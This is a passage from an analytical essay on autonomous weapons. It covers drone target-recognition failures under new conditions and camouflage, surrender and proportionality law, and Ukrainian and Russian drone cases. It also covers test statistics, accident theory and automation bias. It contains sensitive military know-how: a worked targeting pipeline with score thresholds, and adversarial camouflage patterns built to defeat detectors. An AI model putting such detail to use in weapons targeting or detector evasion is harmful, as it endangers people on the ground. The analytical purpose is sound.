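Shaya also found that better data on some vehicles can make a network worse at recognising others. At a 45-degree gap, the network correctly named 22.4% of vehicles when its training images showed no type from the test angle. When they showed most types from that angle, it correctly named only 9.0% of vehicles of the remaining types, and mostly mistook them for types shown from that angle. If a weapon's recogniser behaved in the same way, adding new overhead images of enemy tanks, but not of lorries, to its training data might cause it to mistake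 more lorries for tanks.

Naming one of 40 civilian models is harder than telling a tank from a car, so 22.8% is not an estimate of how often a weapon would be right. But the comparison shows that a score of 97% in one place can be a poor guide to accuracy in another.

Camouflage causes similar trouble in ordinary photographs. In *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (2026), Stein, Eker and colleagues, most of whom work at the Dutch research organisation TNO, trained a detector on pictures of 15 types of military vehicle without camouflage. They then tested it on vehicles under foliage, netting or multi-spectral camouflage, which is meant to work against several kinds of sensor. The detector did substantially worse, even though the pictures were mostly close-ups in which a person could see the vehicle clearly. It mainly struggled to tell similar types apart when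 the camouflage covered their distinguishing features.

The researchers recovered part of the loss by using image-editing AI to add artificial camouflage to the training pictures. On a 100-point scale that measures how well a detector finds and names objects, this raised the score by 20.1 points for foliage and 14.4 for netting. Multi-spectral camouflage was harder to imitate, and the gain was 4.4 points after the team adapted the editing software using 14 real examples.

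More varied training clearly helps when engineers know roughly what the disguise will look like. But the opponent chooses the disguise, and can also target the detection software directly. *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025) describes vehicle patterns that were designed to defeat detectors and remained effective at various distances and in simulated bad weather.

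Using a larger network does not reliably prevent a loss of accuracy in new conditions. In *SULAND v2* (2026), a test of software that detects surface landmines, the detectors that did best in familiar conditions were not always the best in new terrain and light, and larger models did not consistently keep more of their accuracy. *A Benchmark for Vehicle Attribute Classification in Cross-Domain Surveillance Scenarios* (Silva and Remer, 2026) compared four networks on 84,835 vehicle images from Brazil. Moving to a different kind of setting affected the results more than the choice of network did.

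Models that combine vision and language may generalise better, because they learn from a much wider range of images than a collection of military vehicle images contains. *Zero-Shot Scene Understanding for Automatic Target Recognition Using Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) tested this approach, without training the models for the task, on vehicles between one and five kilometres away and on computer-generated desert scenes with artificial rain. Simulated rain is easy to produce and repeat, but it contains only the effects its designers included, so a weapon would still need tests in real storms.

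### A fighter who may be surrendering

People are the hardest of these targets, because whether an attack is lawful can depend on what a person is doing at that moment. A soldier firing a rifle is a legitimate target, but ten seconds later the same soldier, in the same uniform, may have dropped it and raised both hands. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions forbids attacks on anyone who clearly expresses an intention to surrender, or whose wounds leave them unable to defend themselves, provided they commit no hostile act and don't try to escape.

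*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, an article in the *Texas National Security Review*, disputes the claim by critics of autonomous weapons that machines can't make such distinctions because they can't understand intentions. It argues that in a war between regular armies, picking out a tank or a bunker is a matter of recognising objects, and that machines can already match clothing to an enemy uniform. It says that machines don't need to infer an intention to surrender either, because the law puts the burden on surrendering soldiers to make their intention clear, for example by laying down their arms and raising their hands. The article maintains that machines can reliably recognise these patterns and that some platforms already do.

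This answers the objection about intentions well, but the gesture may still be hard to recognise. Smoke may hide a soldier's hands, an injured soldier may be able to raise only one arm, and one person in a trench may surrender while the next keeps shooting. Shaya's results give reason to doubt that a recogniser that works on a training ground will work as well in a ruined village. But testers can stage surrenders in smoke and rubble, count the mistakes and retrain the software. Better AI may well overcome this part of the problem, as it may with ships and tanks, because people can check the answers.

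The article's treatment of wounded soldiers is less convincing. It points out that the legal standard for attackers depends on the information reasonably available to them, so it is lower for a pilot than for an infantryman who can hear the wounded screaming. For machines, this could mean a lower standard for weapons with poor sensors than for those with good ones. The law limits this by requiring attackers to do everything feasible to verify their targets, but somebody still has to decide whether a better sensor, or a person watching through a camera, was feasible.

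Other legal judgements have no measurable answer. The law forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. Suppose destroying a bridge would delay an enemy brigade by a day and probably kill three civilians. AI might estimate both more accurately than any staff officer could, but the law doesn't specify how many civilian deaths a day's delay would justify. Boulanin considered it debatable whether anyone could, or should, put such principles into terms a computer can reason with.

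Engineers could ask a hundred military lawyers to judge thousands of imagined attacks and train a program on their answers. Where the lawyers agreed, the program might match them very closely. Where sixty would approve an attack and forty would forbid it, the engineers would have to decide whether a simple majority was enough. They would be making that moral choice in advance for every later attack, much as the designer of a mine does when choosing its threshold. More capable AI could apply the choice more consistently, but that wouldn't be evidence that the choice was right.

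A correct legal answer may not be enough either. In 2004 Scharre was in a sniper team near the Afghan border with Pakistan when a girl of five or six walked around their position with two goats, reporting on the team to Taliban fighters by radio. In his account, she was taking part in hostilities, so the laws of war allowed the team to shoot her, but none of them suggested it. He argues that a machine programmed to kill lawful combatants would have attacked her. If so, a better recogniser would only have made her death more certain. A modern language model might well predict that almost everyone would condemn the shot, but its designers would still have to decide when, if ever, such predictions should override the rule about lawful targets.

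*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* argues that commanders can make these judgements before launch instead of handing them over to the machine, and that the law mainly regulates how people use a weapon. If an anti-tank weapon might mistake heavy construction vehicles for tanks, the commander has to consider whether there are any in the area, whether another weapon would put fewer civilians at risk, and whether the likely harm is excessive, which leaves the weapon with only the task of recognising tanks.

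A commander's judgement at launch holds only while the situation stays the same. A road that was empty at launch may be full of refugees when the weapon reaches it. A commander who sends a weapon against tanks in an uninhabited desert may be able to rely on the original judgement for hours, but in a city it could be wrong within minutes.

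## Which kinds of decision programming do weapons use in 2026?

A commander can set rules that limit where a weapon may search and for how long, which reduces the risk that a judgement made at launch will go out of date. The same weapon may recognise tanks with a trained network, accept or reject each recognition by comparing its score with a threshold, and plan its own route to the search area. Many drones now in use mix kinds of decision programming in this way, so we have to look at each function separately to see what people have delegated to the weapon.

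### One drone, function by function

In a hypothetical mission, an officer sends a drone to attack tanks in a marked area for twenty minutes, without a radio link. Its camera takes ten pictures a second. A trained recogniser draws a box around each object it detects and gives the box a class, such as "tank" or "lorry", and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Other parts of the program determine what the drone does with this information.

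| Function | Decision programming | What people set beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Flying to the area | A planner, or a fixed list of waypoints | The destination and the cost of distance and danger, or the route itself |
| Naming objects | A trained recogniser | The training pictures and the list of classes |
| Counting an object as a target | A threshold on the score | The value, here 0.9 for "tank" |
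| Permitting an attack | Rules | The area and the twenty minutes |
| Choosing among permitted targets | A rule such as "nearest first", or a planner | The rule, or the value of each kind of target |
| Final approach | Software that tracks the object and steers towards it | How the drone should fly the attack |

Suppose the camera picks up a lorry and three tanks. The drone rejects the lorry, which scores 0.96 as a lorry rather than as a tank. It also rejects a tank that scores 0.93 but stands 200 metres outside the area, and a tank under netting whose score of 0.84 is too low. The third tank stands in the open inside the area and scores 0.91, so the drone attacks it. If two tanks had qualified and the drone had chosen between them by weighing the value of each against the chance of reaching it, that choice would have been goal-oriented.

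A score of 0.9 doesn't mean a 90% chance that the object is a tank. Engineers can estimate the actual chance by collecting a hundred objects that scored about 0.9 and counting the tanks. If only 70 are tanks, they can raise the threshold or correct the scores. But the correction may fail in a new place, because recognisers often lose accuracy there.

The time limit also affects the chance of a false alarm. In twenty minutes the drone examines 12,000 pictures. If the recogniser wrongly reports a tank in one picture in 10,000, and these errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.9999¹²⁰⁰⁰, or about 70%. Halving the time reduces it to 45%. Designers could require three detections in a row, which would make a false alarm almost impossible if the errors were independent, but in practice they aren't, because a bus that looks like a tank in one picture will probably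 look like one in the next.

A person would be back in the loop if the drone sent its boxes to a pilot, who would pick one and leave the final approach to the software. The recogniser, tracker and airframe could stay the same.

### Guidance on Ukrainian drones

Ukraine's most common use of AI on attack drones works much like this. A pilot flies a first-person-view (FPV) drone by watching its camera feed. The last stretch of the flight is the hardest, according to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, which draws on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and with manufacturers. Portable jammers protect valuable equipment within a radius of 200 to 300 metres, hills and buildings can block the signal, and a delay of two or three seconds makes a moving vehicle very hard to hit.

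Last-mile guidance takes over for this stretch. The Ukrainian company The Fourth Law sells a module with a camera and a small computer for $50 to $100. The pilot finds a lorry on the screen and flips a switch. The software then draws a red square around the lorry, tracks it from frame to frame and flies the drone into it. The VGI-9, a widely used rival system, can hit vehicles moving at up to 80 km/h. Its cruise control holds the drone's height, speed and direction while the drone crosses a jammed area.

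With either module, the drone is a homing munition, because a person has already chosen the target. Janes also reported that the operator of a Ukrainian AI-enabled drone typically selects the target. In June 2025, the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* found that drones with machine learning still generally needed an operator for tasks such as identifying a target.

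A module from another company, ZIR System, includes a recogniser that can label infantry, artillery and tanks as well as civilian cars and minivans. It detects targets and locks on to them from a kilometre away. According to CSIS, users can also upload a mission to find and attack, without communications, targets within a set zone. The same hardware could therefore either assist a pilot or search by itself, depending on the mission.

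CSIS estimated that autonomous navigation raises the success rate of drone strikes from around 10–20% to around 70–80%. Kirichenko (2025) wrote that AI raises the accuracy of FPV strikes from 30–50% to around 80%. Pilot skill may explain the different starting points. Operators interviewed by CSIS said that most small FPV missions succeeded only 10–15% of the time, but that highly skilled pilots managed 30–50%. If both sets of figures are right, guidance helps less skilled pilots the most.

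If each drone has a chance *q* of hitting, a unit needs 1/*q* drones per hit on average. That is five to ten drones at the old rates and fewer than one and a half at the new ones. CSIS reports similar figures, with one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. But the figures come from interviews rather than a trial that sent drones with and without guidance against the same targets, and units may have used the guided drones on easier missions. Success means hitting within a "reasonable radius", not at a particular point on a tank. The figures measure how often drones reach a target that somebody has chosen, not how well software would choose targets.

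The Lyutyi, a Ukrainian long-range drone that reportedly carried out up to 80% of successful attacks on Russian oil refineries, flies parts of its route by itself, but a person mainly flies the final approach. An FPV pilot, by contrast, hands the final approach to the software. Planners lay out routes for long-range drones in advance, usually with more than 1,000 waypoints to avoid air defences. During the flight, the computer checks the drone's position by comparing sensor readings with stored satellite and terrain data.

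In Operation Spiderweb, in June 2025, Ukrainian quadcopters attacked airfields deep inside Russia. According to Tan, operators selected the final target groups on their screens, but the drones could adjust their course after losing the signal, identify and prioritise targets with onboard vision, and detonate on impact. The software may therefore have had some choice among the aircraft in a group. Parked military aircraft are fairly easy to recognise because they are large, distinctive and still. Tan's description of the drones' capabilities doesn't show how many of them lost their signal and finished the attack alone.

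Ukraine has also experimented with drones that select their own targets, but it has not adopted the technology widely. *Вперше росіян на полі бою знищив український ШІ безпілотник* (Сизов, 2026) reports that the developer Oleksandr Kokhanovskyi described one such experiment near Bakhmut to *New Scientist*. He said the drones lost contact with their operators on entering a set area, then searched it and attacked without further human involvement. Destroyed equipment and dead Russian soldiers were later found there. Kokhanovskyi was describing his own field, and nobody could watch the attacks because the drones had no link to their operators. The account's dates also conflict, since it places the experiment about two years before June 2026 but during Ukraine's counteroffensive, which took place in 2023.

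### Switchblade and Altius

Some weapons can do more by themselves than their users allow. Earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, a loitering munition made by the American company AeroVironment, could keep pursuing a selected target after losing the link to their operators. But operators largely flew them by hand, as Tan explains, and gave up control only for the final dive, so a person found and chose the target before the software finished the attack.

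Anduril's Altius 600 and 700 drones can recognise and track targets and coordinate as a group under one operator when connected to the company's Lattice software. Anduril has marketed the Altius as having an operator on the loop, which would let it attack unless the operator intervened. But in a 2023 interview, the company's chief executive said that the operator must decide whether to attack each potential target, which puts the operator in the loop.

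Both descriptions could be accurate if they refer to different settings of the same weapon. Switching between them might require changing only one rule, from "attack if the operator approves" to "attack unless the operator objects", without changing how the drone recognises tanks. The public evidence on the Altius is mostly the company's own statements, and a buyer cannot tell from the airframe which setting a unit uses in combat.

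### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The Kargu-2, a small Turkish attack drone made by STM, became famous because of a 2021 United Nations report on the Libyan civil war. According to Tan, Libyan government forces used it to identify and engage supply convoys and retreating fighters without a data connection between the operator and the munition. Some analysts concluded that it had been fully autonomous. STM disputes this and says a human operator carries out the drone's precision strikes.

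The lack of a data connection does not show whether the Kargu-2 chose its own target. A pilot might have locked the drone on to a lorry before the link dropped, as Ukrainian pilots now do routinely, or the drone might have flown into an area with no target selected and picked the lorry itself. Only the second would make the Kargu-2 an autonomous weapon. To tell which happened, investigators would need the drone's mission settings or a record of its last commands. STM's denial is not decisive either, because the company knows the product best but has a commercial interest in the answer.

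### The dispute over Russia's V2U

The physical evidence about the V2U, a Russian loitering munition, is better because Ukraine has recovered several. On 9 June 2025, Ukraine's military intelligence described the V2U's key feature as an ability to "autonomously search for and select targets" (Hubina, 2025, *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone*). Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025) said this would be a significant step if the reports were true.

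According to CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, the drone carries an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer suited to running neural networks, and reportedly uses a trained version of YOLOv5. YOLOv5 is a publicly available recogniser that produces boxes, classes and confidence scores like those in the invented example. Drones recovered in June and July 2025 still had modems for the mobile phone network, so an operator could have had some contact with them. Those recovered in October and November had no modem or other means of external communication.

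CSIS also describes a May 2025 incident in which seven V2Us detected a group of vehicles and civilians, left their planned mission, circled, and attacked together. It treats this as evidence that the drones selected targets and made decisions as a group. But the attack came before the first reported recovery of a V2U without a modem, so the seven drones may have had modems, in which case an operator could have redirected them. Calibre Defence's *Russia’s V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* adds that, according to Ukrainian intelligence, a pilot can also fly the V2U using its camera.

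The evidence for swarming is weaker. V2Us have flown in groups of six or seven with coloured or patterned wings. CSIS suggests that their cameras may recognise these markings, but acknowledges that this is an inference. OECD's *Russian AI Drone V2U Autonomously Attacks Civilians in Ukraine* (2025), an incident database entry, mentions attacks on people at markets, but an AI program wrote the summary from a news article, so it adds little evidence.

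Experts also disagree about what to call the V2U. In July 2026, CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* stated that "no one has fielded true end-to-end edge autonomy", where "edge" means on the weapon itself. Its next sentence called the V2U "fully autonomous", and it later said that Russia was already fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine.

These statements are easier to reconcile if they use different standards. For the first, CSIS required a machine to receive a goal, plan its own route, navigate without GPS, find and identify the target, and choose how to strike. The second may require only that no operator is involved after launch. A drone with no radio that follows a planned route and attacks the first object with a high enough score would meet only the second standard. The V2U may be such a drone, since CSIS's account of the May attack mentions a preplanned mission. But *Defining Autonomy*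 doesn't explain the difference, so this is a charitable reading.

The missing modems are good evidence that nobody could control the later drones in flight. They don't show that the drones chose their targets, because a cruise missile can also fly without a communications link and hit a building that somebody has selected. Combined with the onboard recogniser and Ukrainian reports of how the drones behaved, the missing modems make it likely that the later V2Us were autonomous weapons in the Pentagon's sense. This evidence reveals little about how much planning the software did and doesn't show how well it recognised targets. Calibre Defence considers recognising armoured vehicles and howitzers quite achievable for such a drone, but thinks it would struggle to identify the civilian vehicles that soldiers often use near the front.

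### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

A fatal attack in July 2026 involved a much cheaper Russian drone, the Molniya, which volunteers first built in garages. CSIS put its initial cost at about $300. Its usual guidance resembles Ukraine's. The operator locks on to an object, and if the link fails, software follows it by contrast and motion. The software can do this without classifying the object as, for example, a tank or a bus.

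Russia has since tested a version that apparently does recognise objects. On 3 July, Zakharchenko reported in *AI-Controlled Russian Drones Spotted in Mass Use in Zaporizhzhia* (2026) that AI-enabled Molniyas might evade conventional drone detectors. Three days later, one of a group of about six Molniyas killed three civilians at a petrol station. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises a *New York Times* investigation in which Ukrainian experts said that the drones had cameras but no antennas for communicating with an operator, and sent no radio signals. The experts also examined an unencrypted minicomputer that held terrain images for navigation. They said its code showed which kinds of target the drone had been trained to recognise.

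The experts believe that an operator programs the drone to fly to a place, such as a petrol station, and that the drone then picks its final target there, such as propane tanks. Who chose the target therefore depends partly on whether the target is the petrol station, which a person chose, or the tank or a lorry parked beside it, which the software chose. CNN Brasil's *Drone russo guiado por IA mata três civis em ataque na Ucrânia* (2026) reports that the drone hit a wall and exploded before it reached its target, spraying the area with fragments. The three people may therefore have died because of a flying error rather than because the recogniser selected them.

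This evidence is stronger than the evidence for the Kargu-2 because it includes hardware and code. The newspaper's reporters also photographed the minicomputers in two recovered drones. But the account relies on officials of a country at war, and the article didn't show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three. Dubow (2026), in *How Russia Developed the First Killer AI Drone*, says only that the incident "may be" the first time Russia used a drone that relied entirely on onboard AI to target and detonate. Ukraine has been testing systems in Crimea that select targets independently, according to its former defence minister. No deaths had been reported by late August.

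Footage of a strike is weaker evidence of how a weapon is programmed than recovered hardware. A Russian operator of the more expensive Lancet drone told an interviewer that an AI feature called "Ira" could take over the final approach. But when the Lancet's maker reported hits on fast Ukrainian sea drones, Ukrainian specialists who studied the video told CSIS that the flight path looked more like a human pilot's.

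### Software that commands many weapons

A drone that makes no decisions itself may still carry out one that software made elsewhere. Ukraine uses about 400 types of drone and hundreds of thousands of individual drones each month, so its forces need a common system to track them. Delta, which volunteers began in 2016 as a digital map for soldiers in the Donbas, now does much of this tracking. CSIS reports that Delta combines information from drones, satellites, microphones, electronic sensors and civilians' messages. It also helps units identify friendly forces, keep their drones out of each other's way and analyse live video with AI.

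In March 2026 the Pentagon made the American Maven Smart System a formal programme and effectively the backbone of its plan to connect the armed services' sensors and weapons. CSIS points out that the system's makers built it for intelligence and targeting, not for planning missions or directing thousands of uncrewed machines in real time.

A program can assign targets across many weapons without sophisticated AI. If an Army drone spots a missile launcher and the nearest suitable weapon is a loitering munition on a Navy ship, a program could match them with one rule, such as "use the closest weapon that can destroy the target". A more elaborate program could compare thousands of pairings and save scarce missiles for later. Either program could also rank the targets, and that ranking affects who gets attacked more than any adjustment to a munition's steering.

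*Defining Autonomy* argues on these grounds that the software that commands weapons, not the weapons themselves, now makes lethal decisions, and that the Pentagon's definition should cover that software. The first claim goes further than CSIS's own evidence. CSIS writes that a typical drone strike in Ukraine takes three to six people, including a commander who decides whether to attack. It also writes that command software will "soon" select and engage targets without an operator and will "eventually" extend autonomous decisions to the whole process. For now, the software mostly influences what people decide. Tan similarly observes that in the Iran war, AI automated or advised on steps before and after a weapon was fired.

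That influence can still be large. Suppose a program recommends 600 strikes in an eight-hour shift and one officer has to approve or reject each one. With no breaks, the officer has an average of 48 seconds per strike. If the officer approves 98% of them, the approval rate alone doesn't show whether the recommendations are excellent or the officer has stopped checking them. Testers could find out by adding known mistakes to the list in an exercise and counting how many the officer catches.

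If software chooses the targets and nobody checks the list, even a munition that only flies to given coordinates becomes part of an autonomous weapon. The software that chooses the target and the software that guides the final approach may run hundreds of kilometres apart and come from different companies.

### Why the labels keep changing

Mixed systems help to explain why Scharre labelled self-driving cars differently in 2015 and 2018. A car that plans its route to a destination may also keep to the speed limit by a fixed rule and brake when an obstacle comes within a set distance. Whether the car counts as automated or autonomous depends on which of these functions the speaker has in mind.

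Navigation by pictures illustrates the renaming Scharre noticed, from "autonomous" to "automated" once a machine exists. Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN's *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ* points out that Tomahawk missiles were comparing camera images with stored pictures of the ground in the 1980s. Drones that do a similar job with newer software now count as examples of AI autonomy, although the older missiles rarely come up in that discussion.

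Marketing and loose usage, by contrast, overstate autonomy. Tech Policy Press' *Military AI* notes that people often call platforms "autonomous" when they rely on pre-programmed automation. In Ukraine, which has no legal definition of the term, the armed forces use "autonomous" and "unmanned" interchangeably, according to CSIS's study of Ukrainian drones. By that usage, a drone that a pilot steers all the way to its target could be called autonomous.

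The same CSIS study defined autonomy as a machine's ability to reach goals with little supervision in complex and unpredictable surroundings, and concluded that it was not yet present on the battlefield in Ukraine. Tan uses the Pentagon's definition and considers the radar-hunting Harpy of the early 1990s arguably an autonomous weapon.

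## Can people foresee what each kind of system will do?

An officer who launches the Harpy needs to know what it is likely to attack, whether we call it automated or autonomous. Scharre argues that machines become harder to predict as they become more sophisticated. He illustrates this with a household device that was working perfectly.

### The house at 84 degrees

Scharre bought a Nest, a "learning" thermostat that tracks its owners' habits and adjusts the temperature to suit them. His wife, Heather, grew suspicious of it because it sometimes didn't follow her instructions, although it was following earlier ones from him. The night before they came home from a summer holiday, he set it online to 70°F (21°C), but they arrived to find the house at 84°F (29°C). He had forgotten to turn off "auto-away", so when the hallway sensor detected no movement, the thermostat went back to its energy-saving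 setting for an empty house.

The Nest feature that surprised Scharre followed a fixed rule, "If nobody moves in the hallway, go to 84 degrees." Anyone with a complete list of the active settings could have predicted the hot house, but he had lost track of one of them. Scharre concludes that the features that made the Nest "smarter" also made it harder to anticipate. Because this feature didn't depend on learning, the story is better evidence about rule-based programs with many settings than about machines that learn. Patriot's commanders had a similar problem in 2003, when an order to prepare caused the system to fire because it was in an automatic mode.

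### Mechanism, outcome and explanation

An officer may want to know how a weapon will respond to a particular sensor reading, or what will happen if they switch it on at a particular place and time. After an attack, investigators will want to know why the weapon hit what it did. People may be able to answer one of these questions about a weapon but not the others.

The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, makes part of this distinction in *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019). The paper separates predictability in a narrow sense, knowing the process by which a system works, from predictability in a broad sense, knowing the outcome. It also separates both from reliability, which measures how often a system fails. For example, people can know that a rifle jams once in every thousand shots without being able to tell which shot will jam.

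The table compares the kinds of program. It divides goal-oriented systems into planners and learned policies because people can examine a planner's reasoning much more easily than a learned policy's.

| Decision programming | Response to known readings | Outcome in a given place | Explanation afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold control | Easy to predict | Depends on who or what comes near | Simple, but says only that the reading was high enough |
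| Rule-based program | Predictable with a full list of rules and settings | Also depends on combinations of readings that nobody considered | Possible if the system recorded its inputs and settings |
| Planner with a goal | Predictable with a copy of the software and its current estimates | The result may be easier to predict than the route | Possible if the system recorded how it scored its options |
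| Learned policy | Usually predictable only by running it | Depends on how closely the place resembles the training and tests | A replay may reproduce the action without giving a reason |

Scharre's claim fits the second column well but the third less well, because the outcome also depends on the surroundings, even for a device as simple as a mine. The ICRC considers all autonomous weapons unpredictable to some degree in this broad sense, because their surroundings trigger the attack. It holds that machine learning adds unpredictability in the narrow sense.

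A more sophisticated program can even make the outcome easier to predict. Nobody could list every movement of a homing missile's fins before launch, but those movements make it much more likely to hit the aircraft the pilot chose. Suppose 60 out of 100 drones reach their destination on a fixed route, while 90 out of 100 get there if they plan their own routes. An officer who uses the planner knows less about where each drone will fly but can be more confident that it will arrive. The planner is a good choice over empty desert, but it may not be if the unknown route could cross a town.

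*The Black Box, Unlocked* (Holland Michel, 2020), a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), found that the predictability and understandability of military AI are not fixed or universally measurable, according to a summary in *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand, 2021). Both depend on the user's ability to understand the system and on where it operates. A manufacturer therefore can't give a drone a single predictability score, because a new recruit in a city might be unable to anticipate its behaviour even if an engineer could do so on a test range.

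Explaining an event afterwards helps investigators find out whether it could happen again and whether the people responsible could reasonably have expected it. The explanation may also matter legally. Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026) discusses whether an AI process can count as discriminating if nobody can explain its outcome. One possible answer is that people already trust some processes they can't explain, if the results have been good in tests. For example, they trust a dog to detect explosives.

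But a system that has done well in one place may do badly in another, and an explanation of how it works can help people judge whether it will. The radar-image network used the surrounding ground to name vehicles that were missing from the image. Its score looked respectable, but anyone who knew this could have predicted that it would do badly on different ground.

### How many tests are enough?

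If nobody can work out a program's responses in advance, engineers can run it many times and count the failures. Suppose it fails in a fraction *p* of trials, and the result of one trial doesn't affect any other. The chance of getting through *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To rule out a failure rate of *p* with 95% confidence, testers need enough clean trials to make this chance no more than 5%:

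(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05.

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small *p* the natural logarithm of 1 − *p* is about −*p*, so the condition becomes approximately *np* ≥ 3. After *n* trials without a failure, testers can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. If the system fails once, they need over 50% more trials to establish the same limit with the same confidence.

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure |
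|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | About 300 | About 470 |
| 1 in 1,000 | About 3,000 | About 4,700 |
| 1 in 10,000 | About 30,000 | About 47,000 |

Tests of real weapons rarely come near these numbers. Even if the AI agent's 27 intercepts in the X-62A were all independent and free of errors, they would show only that the failure rate was below about 11%. A failure rate of 1 in 1,000 might still be too high, since an army that flew 100,000 missions a month would have about 100 failures every month.

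Trials must also be independent. Three thousand pictures of one tank on one afternoon are closer to a single trial than to 3,000. Simulated trials can share a mistake, since an error in how the simulator models snow will affect every snowy scene.

The other assumption is that the weapon will meet the same mix of situations in war as in the tests. Suppose a recogniser always mistakes a tank for a lorry if a striped tarpaulin covers its side, and one test tank in 10,000 has such a tarpaulin. The chance that 3,000 trials include no such tank is 0.9999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 74%. The testers could then report a failure rate below 1 in 1,000, which would be correct for the tanks on their range. But an enemy could exploit this weakness by putting striped tarpaulins on every tank, as with the branches in the earlier example. The same failures could happen by accident in a new setting if tank crews there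 used striped tarpaulins to keep off the rain.

*Known Unknowns*, a later UNIDIR report by Holland Michel, argues that battlefield data will always vary more than the limited sample engineers use to build and verify a system (quoted in Popular Science, *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields*). UNIDIR (2021) described the resulting failures as "both inevitable and impossible to anticipate".

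The second half of that phrase is true of particular failures, but people can still plan for failure in general. They may not know about the tarpaulins, but they know the recogniser will sometimes be wrong, and they can limit the damage a mistake could do. Spazian and colleagues suggest that this general knowledge may be a basis for anticipating harm, which makes it hard to decide how responsible someone is for a failure nobody could have specified. The ICRC points out that limits on a weapon's task, surroundings, area and operating time can make its effects more predictable. These limits also help keep the weapon in conditions like those it was tested in.

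### Accidents in complicated systems

The testing formula treats a weapon as one object that either works or fails. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the American sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some of the worst accidents happen when several small failures combine. He thought such accidents were unavoidable in systems that have both complex interaction and tight coupling. Complex interaction means that the parts affect one another in ways the operators don't expect or can't see. Tight coupling means that one step follows another so quickly or rigidly that people have little chance to intervene. Perrow called these accidents "normal" because they follow from the system's structure, even though they may be rare.

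His main example was the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, but the control-room light showed only that the valve had received a signal to close. The operators thought the reactor had too much water and reduced the emergency supply. As in Scharre's thermostat example, their actions made sense given their mistaken belief about the amount of water.

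Weapons that share information can interact in similar ways. Suppose each drone in a swarm raises its confidence that an object is a tank whenever another drone reports one. Drone A scores a bus at 0.6 for "tank". Drone B, which had scored it at 0.5, receives A's report and moves to 0.7. Drone A receives B's new score and moves to 0.8, and B then moves to 0.9, the threshold for an attack, although neither has gathered any new evidence about the bus. Each drone might pass every test by itself, because the fault appears only when they fly together.

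Spazian and colleagues warn of such feedback loops, both within a system and between systems, and think they may be more likely where machine learning is involved. They also note that backup measures can make a system more complex or weaken human supervision. Perrow made a similar point about safety devices, since each added part can interact with the others.

Other researchers replied that some organisations run dangerous, complicated systems for years with very few accidents. A group at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control. They found people who trained constantly, reported small errors, kept some spare capacity, and let junior staff halt an operation that looked unsafe. The US Navy's submarines have also had a strong safety record since the sinking of the *Thresher* in 1963 led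 the Navy to introduce a strict safety programme called SUBSAFE. The Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat between 1915 and 1963, and has since lost only the *Scorpion*, in 1968, which had not received SUBSAFE certification.

This is good evidence that accidents depend on more than a system's structure. But a weapon faces an enemy who looks for its weak points, unlike a submarine keeping out sea water. Carrier crews also get daily practice at landing aircraft, while an air defence crew may wait years for its first real attack. The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of American nuclear weapons. There had been no accidental nuclear war, but he found a series of close calls that he thought Perrow's theory explained better.

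Good organisation can improve how an army tests an autonomous weapon and decides when to launch it. It can do much less after launch if nobody can stop the weapon, because a drone has nobody aboard to notice that something is wrong, as a sailor on an aircraft carrier's deck can.

CNAS (2021) therefore considers both the probability of losing control of a weapon and the consequences. Suppose an army launches 100 drones, each with a 1% chance of attacking the wrong target. If their errors are independent, the chance of ten or more wrong attacks is less than one in ten million. If the errors all come from a shared flaw, which some condition triggers on 1% of days, there is a 1% chance that all 100 drones attack the wrong target. The average number of errors is one in both cases, but a disaster is far more likely in the second. Bad orders or training can also lead many soldiers to make the same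 mistake, but soldiers vary more than drones running the same code.

### Following and ignoring a machine's advice

A supervisor can prevent a wrong attack only if they recognise that the machine is wrong. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine more than its performance justifies. The opposite tendency, to reject a machine's advice when the machine is more reliable than the person, is called algorithm aversion.

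*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) studied how 9,000 adults, about 1,000 in each of nine countries, used such advice. The samples in China and Russia included only urban adults. Participants judged whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy. After five practice rounds with feedback, each person judged ten more aircraft, with some features hidden and 7 or 10 seconds for each. In most rounds, they then received advice from a supposed AI or human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was correct and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing.

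Participants with the least background in AI changed their answers after AI advice about 20% of the time. The rate peaked at 25% among people with a moderate background and fell to 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think people who know a little about AI become overconfident in it, while those who know more also recognise its limits.

However, changing an answer isn't necessarily a mistake. On average, participants identified 2.65 of the five practice aircraft correctly, hardly more than the 2.5 expected from guessing, so many of them had good reason to listen to an adviser. The experiment therefore shows who was more willing to follow AI advice, but not who relied on it too much.

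In a newer experiment, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026) looked more closely at wrong advice. In May 2025, they gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They used only the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice.

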